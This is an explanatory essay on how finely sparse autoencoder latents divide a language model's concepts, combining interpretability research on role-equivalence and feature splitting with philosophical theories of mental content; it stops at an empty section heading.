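# How Finely Do Sparse Features Divide a Neural Network's Concepts?

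## Sparse features and the question of how finely they divide concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, use SAEs to identify the concepts a network represents. Many dictionary entries look very specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary for the language model GPT-2 small with one entry for Albert Einstein and another for the Android operating system.

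If a dictionary has an entry for Einstein, the network may have a concept of Einstein separate from its concepts of other physicists, or the dictionary may draw finer distinctions in the network's activity than the network uses.

### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much SAE work on transformers concerns the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel: it starts as a representation of the token, each component adds its output to it, and later components take the accumulated sum as their input. Any response a later component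 makes to a concept is therefore based on these sums.

Some of the vector's entries, or neurons, each stand for one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. It was never very plausible that each entry of the residual stream would stand for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can scramble the space with a random linear map, undo the map in the weights that follow, and get an identical model whose individual entries are totally different.

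The linear representation hypothesis places concepts in directions instead. On this view an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum

$$x \approx \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction for one concept and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that concept is present. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". In its strong form the hypothesis covers all concepts, and in its weak form only some of them. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form and a good deal of evidence against the strong one, and they treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

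If concepts are directions, a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 that are mutually perpendicular. It has room for far more that are almost perpendicular, since their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. In superposition, a network uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

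Overlapping feature directions cause interference, because reading along one direction also picks up whatever lies along the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature independently takes the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A readout that takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the negative part as the second makes a mistake only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% when $p$ is one in a hundred. The best linear readout recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. So even in this case, whether the number "contains" two usable features depends on the readout,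 the inputs, and how much error is acceptable.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding many interpretable features therefore does not show that the network had to pack that many concepts into its space.

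### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes a longer list $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero. From that list it then tries to rebuild $x$. In the notation of Leask and colleagues the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a function that makes the list non-negative and sparse. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of the decoder matrix, the reconstruction is the sum

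$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_m(x)\,d_m,$$

in which only the few terms with a non-zero $f_i(x)$ contribute. Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises lists with too much activity, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the lists sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Only some designs include the third, for instance to revive entries that have stopped firing.

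The main designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the values that remain. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values on each input and set the others to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each entry, zero every value below it, and penalise the number of entries that stay on. The ReLU penalty shrinks values as well as reducing how many are active, so the SAE understates how strongly a concept is present. Training could also lower this penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of the decoder columns at one.

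The reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty in the loss depend on the activation vector and the list of features, but not on what the later layers do with the vector. This omission matters most for how finely features divide concepts. If dividing a concept in two lowers the loss, training favours the division, whether or not any later component responds to it.

### Latents, features, width and L0

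A latent is one entry of the dictionary. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair: an activation rule, which determines when and how strongly the latent fires, and a decoder direction, the vector it then adds to the reconstruction. Because the encoder determines whether a latent fires, an SAE can learn the right direction for a feature while the latent with that direction almost never fires (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026). Shi and colleagues tested 22 known features, each with a closely matching decoder direction (cosine similarity above 0.90). For 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained dictionary, and up to 17 in a degraded one, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present.

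A feature, by contrast, is a property that the studied network represents or uses. A latent may or may not capture a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a fact about the dictionary for a fact about the network.

Features have proved hard to define exactly. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes any that a network might discover before people do. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. This definition also does not settle how fine a feature should be, because a larger network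 might devote neurons to finer properties. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that a feature's activity both predict a concept and causally affect how the model behaves with respect to that concept.

Dictionary width is the number of latents in an SAE, and L0 is the average number active on one input. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. From the narrowest to the widest, reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9. The widest SAE thus describes a token with about as many latents as the narrowest, but its dictionary is 128 times as large. Dividing width by L0 shows that the average latent is active on about one token in 22 in the narrowest SAE and one in 2,200 in the widest. Some of the added latents carry information that the narrowest SAE missed, while others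 are narrower versions of latents it already had (splitting). Both kinds will tend to look specific because they fire so rarely.

Researchers choose a dictionary's width, and it is not a count of the model's features. The largest dictionary that Shi and colleagues discuss, for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. They also cite the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, which warn that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

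### When a distinction makes no difference

A dictionary could have one latent for A and another for B, each firing where its label predicts, even though nothing the network does afterwards depends on which of the two was active. The dictionary would then draw a distinction that the network doesn't use, at least as far as those two latents are concerned. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, raises the more general question of whether an SAE's strange behavior reflects something interesting in the network or a distortion that the SAE imposes.

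Braun and colleagues (2024), in a study summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single direction along which the activations varied a great deal. When they replaced the activation's value along that direction with its value from other inputs, at every token after the first, the model's output barely changed. They also trained an SAE to preserve the model's output and later activations, and it had two latents in the same cluster. The intervention acted on the whole direction at once and did not compare the 593 latents pair by pair. Still, hundreds of distinctions along a direction seem unlikely to matter much to the output if scrambling the direction hardly affects it.

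A precise version of the idea needs a definition. Let $F$ be the computation that leads from the activation vector $x$ to whatever one counts as the output. Take an input on which latent A is active, remove what A writes, and write B's direction at the same strength instead. The output changes by

$$\Delta_{A \to B}(x) = F\big(x - f_A(x)\,d_A + f_A(x)\,d_B\big) - F(x).$$

Role equivalence is defined for a particular output, set of inputs and tolerance. Features A and B are role-equivalent if replacing A with B changes the output by no more than the tolerance on every input in the set where A is active, and replacing B with A does the same on every input in the set where B is active.

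Swapping latents avoids a problem with the simpler method of ablating each one (removing its contribution and running the rest of the network). Suvorikova and colleagues use ablation to define a causal similarity, the cosine between the output changes that the two ablations cause, taken over all inputs. This suits their purpose of matching latents across two dictionaries, where true counterparts should fire together. But two latents that never fire on the same input always score zero, even if they write exactly the same direction, because at least one of the two ablations changes nothing on any given input. Narrow variants of one broad latent often fire on entirely separate inputs, so a low score would reflect when they fire and leave open whether the network treats their contributions differently.

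### An example with two readers

Suppose latent A writes the vector (1, 0.2) and latent B writes (1, −0.2), both at strength one. A later component that reads only the first coordinate receives 1 from each, so it cannot pass on any difference between them, and the latents are role-equivalent for it at any tolerance. A second component that reads only the second coordinate receives 0.2 from A and −0.2 from B, a difference of 0.4. If it also sets negative inputs to zero, as many components do, it responds to A but not to B.

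The answer therefore depends on which readers one counts, and the geometry of the two vectors cannot settle it. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, and Leask and colleagues, who compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small, treated anything above 0.7 as a sign that two latents have similar functions. Yet the second reader gives clearly different outputs for the two vectors. Conversely, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, with a cosine of zero, but the first reader gives the same output for both. Suvorikova and colleagues prove the general result that when the rest of the network acts as a fixed linear map, that map can send perpendicular decoder directions to the same output.

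Whether the latents are role-equivalent depends on the choice of output $F$ and the set of inputs. If $F$ is the model's final prediction, a difference that the second reader picks up but a later layer cancels does not count, whereas it would count if $F$ were the activity of some middle layer. Similarly, if the second reader affects the output only in French text, the latents might be role-equivalent on an English test set but distinct on one that also includes French.

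Role-equivalence with a tolerance is not transitive, so it does not by itself sort a dictionary into a definite number of groups. If a third latent writes (1, −0.6) and the second reader's tolerance is 0.5, then A and B are within tolerance of each other, and so are B and the third latent, but A and the third latent are 0.8 apart.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) fixes all three choices, though for ablations rather than swaps. The study ablates a latent in one SAE and its match in a second SAE trained from a different random starting point, then compares the resulting changes in an image encoder's final output. It uses the final output because that is what the encoder's users receive. The inputs are a stated set of images, with 500 reserved for scoring. A pair passes if its output error is at most 0.25, which is the error when the matched effect has the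 right direction but half the size. The researchers state that they chose this bound, and a stricter one would leave fewer pairs that count as the same.

Role-equivalence of two latents also leaves open whether the network distinguishes A-inputs from B-inputs. The encoder can separate these inputs only because their activation vectors differ somewhere, and the network may respond to that difference through directions that neither latent writes. Equivalence is therefore evidence only against treating these two latents as the network's own way of drawing the distinction.

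### Why the grain matters

People act on claims about narrow features. Barez and colleagues survey work that uses internal representations to monitor models, steer them and remove particular knowledge from them. A mistake about how narrow a feature is affects each use differently.

In their example, a latent for the word "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Someone who wants to edit the model's knowledge of finance might ablate only the first. If both latents write directions that later layers process in the same way, the edit removes a general "bank" signal from financial text, which is cruder than the latent's label implies. The edit will still look precise because the ablated latent fires only in financial text. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses. If it doesn't, they suggest, other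 latents may be carrying the same concept.

A monitor that watches only one of several latents with the same role will miss the cases the others cover. It can also miss cases through absorption, where a latent with a broad label fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over. Merging the latents avoids these gaps, but if the network treats the cases differently, the merged monitor loses a distinction that affects behaviour.

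Explanation depends most on the label. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, report that latents with clear descriptions of when they fire may have weak or unexpected effects on the output, and that few push it in a consistent direction across contexts. A clear description of when a latent fires is therefore poor evidence of what the network uses it for. To say that the network has a concept of Einstein in particular is to claim that the latent's role in the network fits that concept better than it fits "famous physicist" or "the word Einstein". Philosophers who study mental content have long disputed whether any causal role can be that exact.

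## What a causal or behavioural role can settle about a feature's content

The content of a representation is the thing, property or situation it stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes content from its vehicle, the internal state that carries it, and points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. In a language model, the vehicle might be a direction in the residual stream and the content might be Albert Einstein. Finding the direction does not settle what it stands for, because its causes and effects may be consistent with several contents.

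### Rabbits, cats and flies

The philosopher W. V. Quine introduced the best-known example of this problem in *Word and Object*. A linguist is learning an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on other occasions, and speakers assent to it when a rabbit is in view and dissent when none is. This pattern fits the obvious translation, "rabbit", but it fits "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because such a part is in view whenever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which native words mean "same", and changing that decision can make either translation of "gavagai" fit the answers.

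In a passage that *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes, Quine held that if people's dispositions to speak do not settle, even in principle, whether two expressions are alike in meaning, the question has no determinate answer. The linguist has practical reasons to prefer "rabbit", but no objective fact, even an undiscovered one, makes it the right choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem with a simple theory on which a representation stands for whatever causes it. Someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and mistakes it for a cat, which activates the representation CAT. Since paper has now caused CAT, the theory implies that CAT means "cat or crumpled paper", and so the person has made no mistake. Every apparent error widens the content in this way, so the theory makes error impossible.

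A latent labelled "Einstein" that sometimes fires on text about Niels Bohr raises the same difficulty. It might stand for Einstein and fire wrongly on Bohr, or stand for "Einstein or Bohr" and fire correctly on both. We cannot tell which interpretation is right from a list of the inputs on which it fires.

Philosophers often illustrate the problem with a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things and so catches flies. The brain state that triggers the tongue might stand for a fly, for food, or for a small, dark, moving thing. Snapping at a pellet would be a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third. Bergman observes that stray BB gun pellets might reliably cause the state, although it does not seem to stand for pellets.

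One could accept that the frog's state has no determinate content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* objects that anyone who accepts this for neurons that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot would probably have to accept it for many human mental states too, which would conflict with the best theories in cognitive science. The objection seems weaker for language models, since no comparably established science yet depends on their internal states having exact contents.

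### Theories of what fixes content

Informational theories start from reliable correlation. In Fred Dretske's version, a state R indicates a condition C if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor wherever only visitors ring doorbells. Indication alone cannot explain misrepresentation, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On his account, it acquires this function when selection or learning recruits it for that purpose.

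Dretske himself saw a difficulty in the case of some ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that guide them along the magnetic field, down to sediment without oxygen. The magnets' function may be to indicate low oxygen or to indicate magnetic north. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria upwards to their death, the bacteria's magnets have misrepresented something only if their function is to indicate low oxygen.

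A similar question arises for language models, because all their information about Einstein comes from text. A latent might represent the man or the strings that mention him. Dretske replied that if a creature can keep learning new routes to the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearer causes for its state to represent. The view that a latent represents the man fits better if it fires on "Einstein", "the author of general relativity" and his name in Russian than if it fires on a single string. But Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is finite after all. The objection also applies to a language model, because its weights stop changing when training ends.

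Teleological theories base a representation's content on its function, usually meaning what natural selection favoured it for doing. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the representation. Snapping helped ancestral frogs survive only when food was there, so on her theory the state that triggers a frog's snapping means "frog food". Critics reply that this makes contents too specific. Snapping at an infected fly didn't help the frog, and neither did snapping at a healthy fly with a crow nearby, so the content should apparently be "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

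Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the representation. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that the system never had. The content is therefore something like "small, dark and moving". Her account covers sensory states, and it is difficult to extend because some contents, such as tomorrow's events, cannot cause the thoughts that represent them.

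Nicholas Shea adds that one may attribute content to an internal state only if the state has a pivotal role in how the system generalises to new cases, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). This condition excludes states that merely correlate with something in familiar cases, but it doesn't distinguish between two contents that lead to the same behaviour in every new case.

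PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists the indeterminacy of functions as the main objection to these accounts. Selection can separate two effects that always occur together if only one of them helped the organism. For example, selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they thump. Selection is less able to separate successive steps in one causal chain. The frog's detector helped the frog both by responding to small dark things and by getting it fed, so either could count as the detector's function.

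Training a network resembles selection in that it favours changes to the weights that improve the network's predictions. On a teleological theory, the function of a network's internal state could therefore be whatever it contributed to those predictions. SAE training, by contrast, favours a latent because it helps to reconstruct activation vectors with few active latents. On the same theory, the latent's function is therefore reconstruction, and if anything has the function of representing Einstein, it is a state of the network itself.

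Functional-role theories identify a state's content with its causal role, including its effects on other representations. They too have trouble with error. If a role consists of what a state is actually disposed to do, the state cannot fail to perform it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If an "Einstein" state also responds to Bohr, that response is part of its role and doesn't count as an error. Another difficulty is holism, the view that each concept's content depends on its relations to all the others. Two training runs that differed anywhere would then share no concepts. Some functionalists appeal to a state's normal role, which makes error possible again but requires a standard for what is normal.

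### Content from a place in a causal model

Causal abstraction provides one such standard, in the form of a simpler causal model that the network is supposed to implement. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task in which a child or a network sees two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple circuit solves the task with four inputs and three further variables:

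$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. To test whether a network implements this circuit, one needs a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the circuit, and a matching translation $\omega$ for interventions. The network $\mathcal{L}$ implements the circuit $\mathcal{H}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers,

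$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the circuit and running that.

In the circuit, if $A_3$ and $A_4$ stand for the expressions on the two faces and $C$ stands for the answer, then $B_2$ stands for the two faces having the same expression. Whatever part of the network corresponds to $B_2$ inherits that content. Geiger and colleagues test this result against three conditions from earlier work by Harding. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. $B_2$ meets all three, because its value reflects whether the expressions match when the circuit runs normally, the answer depends on it, and forcing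 it to 0 when both faces are smiling produces a wrong answer.

Their hand-built example also shows how an account based on role can be coarser than one based on firing. In the first layer of a small network, two neurons compute

$$h_3 = \max(0,\, x_3 - x_4), \qquad h_4 = \max(0,\, x_4 - x_3).$$

One neuron fires when the third input is larger than the fourth, and another fires when the fourth is larger, so they never fire together. A catalogue based on firing would therefore list two specific concepts. But the next layer applies the same weights to both neurons and receives only their sum, $|x_3 - x_4|$. Swapping one neuron's contribution for the other's changes nothing downstream, so the two are exactly role-equivalent there. Causal abstraction assigns the pair a single variable, whether the two inputs are the same.

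Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for this task found no set of hidden neurons corresponding to $B_1$ or $B_2$. The researchers did find the circuit after rotating the space of a hidden layer's activations, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions.

This account takes the contents of the network's inputs and outputs as given, so Quine's problem still arises for them. If $A_3$ and $A_4$ stood for undetached parts of faces, $B_2$ would stand for a relation between those parts, and nothing in the circuit would change.

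What a circuit represents also depends on which translations are allowed. Suppose another circuit has one variable for whether the first pair matches and a second for the final answer, which it computes from all four inputs in one step. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but its two variables agree exactly when that pair matches, so one can recover $B_2$ by comparing them. If that translation is allowed, the circuit implements the original and represents whether the second pair matches; otherwise it has no such content.

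With no limit on translations, the account becomes almost empty. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that, under mild conditions, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task under some translation. These translations are complicated, and Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in practice. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, because later parts of a network can easily use information in that form. This restriction is reasonable, but some small networks clearly store information non-linearly.

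Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition as an account of what a researcher could in principle control, but they think a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child has learned the circuit for shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, the internal state at best represents sameness within some limited domain. Testing generalisation can therefore show that a proposed content was too broad, but it cannot distinguish between contents that lead to the same predictions for every new case.

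### Concepts that always occur together

Suppose that in every text of a data set, concept A applies exactly when concept B does. Then any latent's probability of firing is the same given A as given B, as is every other statistic of its firing, so studying when the latent fires on that data can't show which concept it stands for. Methods that alter the network can have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, which repeatedly removes the directions that carry information about a property, fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content.

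Fodor used a more general version of this argument against teleological theories. He assumed that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and that every figure with three straight sides has three angles. He argued that no history of selection could favour a response to one member of such a pair over a response to the other. The usual reply is that hearts and kidneys have different causal powers, so a mechanism can respond to one without responding to the other, even if the two always occur together.

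Interpretability researchers can often use this reply, because they can write texts that the data set lacks. If nearly every text about Einstein also discusses physics, they can test the feature on a letter about his violin playing. But if two concepts always occurred together in the training data, distinguishing them would not have reduced the training loss, and the network's response to an unusual text may be an accident of how it extrapolates. In that case, a label that covers both concepts is safer than a label for only one.

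Any figure drawn with three sides also has three angles. On the causal view, properties with all the same causal powers are one property. Any difference between thinking of a figure as triangular and thinking of it as trilateral must then lie in the vehicles or in the simpler concepts that make them up. A language model could easily have such a difference, because "triangular" and "trilateral" are different words that occur in different contexts. Two latents, one for each word, might therefore mark a distinction the network uses to choose words, even though both words apply to the same figures. So the argument from co-occurrence limits what firing patterns can show about content, but it does not show that the extra latent is redundant.

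### The encoder is outside the network

A latent's activation is a number that the SAE's encoder computes from a copy of the activation vector. The network under study never computes this number, and none of its components receives it. For example, a TopK SAE that keeps the two largest values might give three latents values of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9 before the cut, so the third goes to zero. On a slightly different input, the third reaches 2.1, so it fires and the second goes to zero. The SAE has replaced one concept with another in its description, although the activation vector has barely changed and nothing in the network need correspond to the limit of two latents.

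Under Harding's conditions, a difference in firing is therefore evidence that the activation vector carries information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information.

Latents still provide information about the network, just as a voltmeter provides information about a circuit it is not part of. If a latent fires on one input and not on another, it has detected a difference between two activation vectors that the network's earlier layers produced. A later neuron might apply the same threshold along the same direction, in which case the latent would copy a distinction that the network does draw. Establishing this match requires separate evidence, which interventions on the later layers can provide. The point at which a latent switches on may be an artefact even when the network uses the difference it detects.

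The argument also helps locate errors. Suppose the "Einstein" latent fires on a text about Bohr. If the model still continues the text correctly, the mistake is probably in the SAE or the latent's label. If the continuation gives Einstein's birthplace as Bohr's, the network itself may have misrepresented Bohr.

### How much difference counts

Quine's example suggests that behavioural roles are too coarse to fix content. In a neural network, exact causal roles have the opposite problem. Let $\delta$ be a small difference between two activation vectors, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output $F$ with respect to the activation. Then

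$$F(x + \delta) - F(x) \approx J\delta.$$

Unless $J$ is zero, the differences it maps to zero form a subspace with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so a difference drawn at random has probability zero of falling in it. Almost any difference between activations therefore changes some output slightly, though the computer's rounding may remove the change. If two activations shared a role only when their effects matched exactly, nearly every use of a concept would have a different role from every other use, even "Einstein" as the fifth word of a text and "Einstein" as the sixth.

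A researcher who wants concepts that apply more than once has to choose how large a difference in effect to ignore. Suppose that swapping one latent for another lowers the probability of a particular next word from 0.412 to 0.409. Nobody would notice this in a single sentence, but over a million such predictions the word would appear about 3,000 fewer times. Someone editing the model's knowledge could reasonably ignore the change, but someone checking for a small bias across all its users could not.

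We can attribute errors to a network only if we tolerate some mismatch between it and the circuit we use to interpret it. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that behaves almost exactly like the equality circuit but treats one pair of different items as the same. We would naturally call this a misrepresentation, but it is not a mistake relative to a second circuit, which has that exception built into $B_2$ and fits the network perfectly. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, with "the same, or this particular pair" in place of "cat or crumpled paper". To call the response an error, we must prefer the first circuit even though it fits less well.

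There can be good reasons for that preference. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler models may predict more successfully, and that a larger system containing the network might tend to correct the response as a mistake. These reasons narrow the choice of tolerance but do not settle it. A tolerance loose enough to allow a simple model may also hide a distinction that rarely matters but has serious consequences when it does. But once researchers fix the output, the inputs and the tolerance, whether two latents fall within that tolerance is a matter of fact.

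### Relations to other representations

A word may have fewer possible translations when considered with the rest of its language than when considered alone. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested a simple version of this idea on networks that classify handwritten digits. Lässig shuffled each network's ten output neurons, one per digit, and tried to identify them from their relations alone, measured as the cosine similarity between each pair of neurons' incoming weights. The reference was the average of these similarities across five networks with known labels. For each of ten test networks, Lässig searched all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons for the one whose similarities came closest to the reference.

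The search identified every neuron in networks trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off hidden neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Both kinds of network classified digits about equally well, so networks that perform similarly on a task can differ greatly in how much information the relations contain.

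The search's performance relative to chance also depended on the number of neurons, improving as Lässig included more. With only two, the search did no better than chance, because similarity is symmetric and swapping the two neurons changes nothing.

These results support the idea that relations narrow content, but only among the interpretations tested. Lässig measures ambiguity as $H(I \mid R)$, the uncertainty about the interpretation $I$ that remains when one knows the representation $R$. In the dropout networks this fell to zero, with the ten digits as the possible interpretations. The experiment did not test whether a neuron stands for the number three, the shape of a written 3 or images that people label "3", which are closer to Quine's alternatives. The method also relies on reference networks with known labels, so it can transfer a label from a labelled network to another but cannot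 establish the label without one.

The networks were small, and the experiment involved no SAE latents. If the idea does extend to latents, the result for two neurons suggests that relations may do little to distinguish two narrow variants of one concept, since both could have nearly the same relations to every other latent.

### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Some interpretability researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. Lewis Smith argues that this plan depends on a strong feature hypothesis. It holds that every concept has a direction, which is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and that each of these directions stands for a simple concept that people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely.

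Smith doubts that there is a natural stock of simple concepts to catalogue. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it is unclear whether "dog" or "greyhound" is simpler. Widening the dictionary does not settle this, since a wide enough SAE could have a separate latent for every data point. Smith compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and cannot see that the result is the opposite of a number system.

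On Smith's view, the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. In small language models processing relative clauses, he found that several latents seemed to mark nouns as singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something more specific. If he is right, descriptions based on those texts were more specific than the latents' role in this part of the computation. His observation is informal, and the more specific pattern may matter elsewhere in the network, since Smith thinks a feature's role need not be the same everywhere.

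Smith also argues that a catalogue would leave some things out. A network that repeats a procedure might keep count of the repetitions, and the count would correspond to nothing in the input text. A network might also behave as if it knew something that none of its internal states stands for, which Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls tacit representation. A chess program, for example, may choose a strong move because a long search favoured it, without any state in the program that stands for the reason.

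The best reply is to give up the strong hypothesis and keep the method. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without supposing that only one level is real, and dictionaries of different widths might likewise serve different purposes. On this view, splitting does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. The counting example is also somewhat weaker, because causal abstraction can assign content to a counter based on its place in an algorithm, whatever the input text. Smith could accept much of this. He thinks that SAEs may be useful for finding examples of worrying features, and that there is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. He objects to treating a catalogue as a guarantee that nothing is missing, and the reply does not provide that guarantee.

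The reply also does not justify every fine distinction in a dictionary. Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Separate latents for investment banks and river banks could meet that standard if the network treats the two differently. If swapping the latents makes no difference that anyone has reason to care about, the wider dictionary does not reveal a finer level of the network's organisation, and the extra latent more likely results from how the SAE was trained.

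## How training splits, combines and absorbs concepts

Splitting, composition and absorption can each lower an SAE's training loss. This loss does not depend on what later layers do, so training can produce the resulting narrow latents whether or not the network uses the distinctions between them.

### How one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*, after training dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three instead, which Dorrell describes as one for digits in base64, one for letters, and one for ASCII characters. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) found groups of related latents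 in SAEs trained on astronomy and computer science abstracts. They call these groups "feature families" because each contains related concepts at several levels of generality.

A small calculation shows why a wider dictionary splits a latent. Suppose that the activation vector for base64 text is a shared direction of length one plus a small offset of length 0.3. The offset is perpendicular to the shared direction and points one of three ways, depending on the kind of string, and the three offsets sum to zero. A single latent that writes the shared direction leaves a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on every token. Three latents, each writing the shared direction plus one of the offsets, leave no error, and only one of them is active at a time. The vector it writes has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.09} \approx 1.044$, so the sum of activations rises from 1 to 1.044. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times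 that sum, the split lowers the loss if

$$0.09 > 0.044\,\lambda, \qquad \text{that is, if } \lambda < 2.04.$$

At a penalty of 2 or more, the original latent would increase the total loss, so it would stop firing. Splitting therefore gives a lower loss at every penalty low enough for the original latent to fire. This also holds for smaller offsets, because the amounts that splitting adds to and removes from the loss shrink together. The result does not depend on whether a later component uses the offset.

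In this example, only the number of latents limits splitting. When latents are scarce, training lowers the loss most by using them for large, frequent patterns. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was more likely to have a latent for a chemical element if the element came up often in the training data. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer elements, so a missing latent for a rare element is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

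Some splits come from the SAE's activation rule instead of its width. Most SAEs do not allow negative activations, so a quantity that varies in both directions may need two latents that write opposite vectors. Sun and colleagues (2025), whose results Dorrell explains, found such pairs in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, among latents active on 10 to 50% of inputs. The pairs disappeared when an SAE for the same network could use negative activations.

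### Many latents for two clusters

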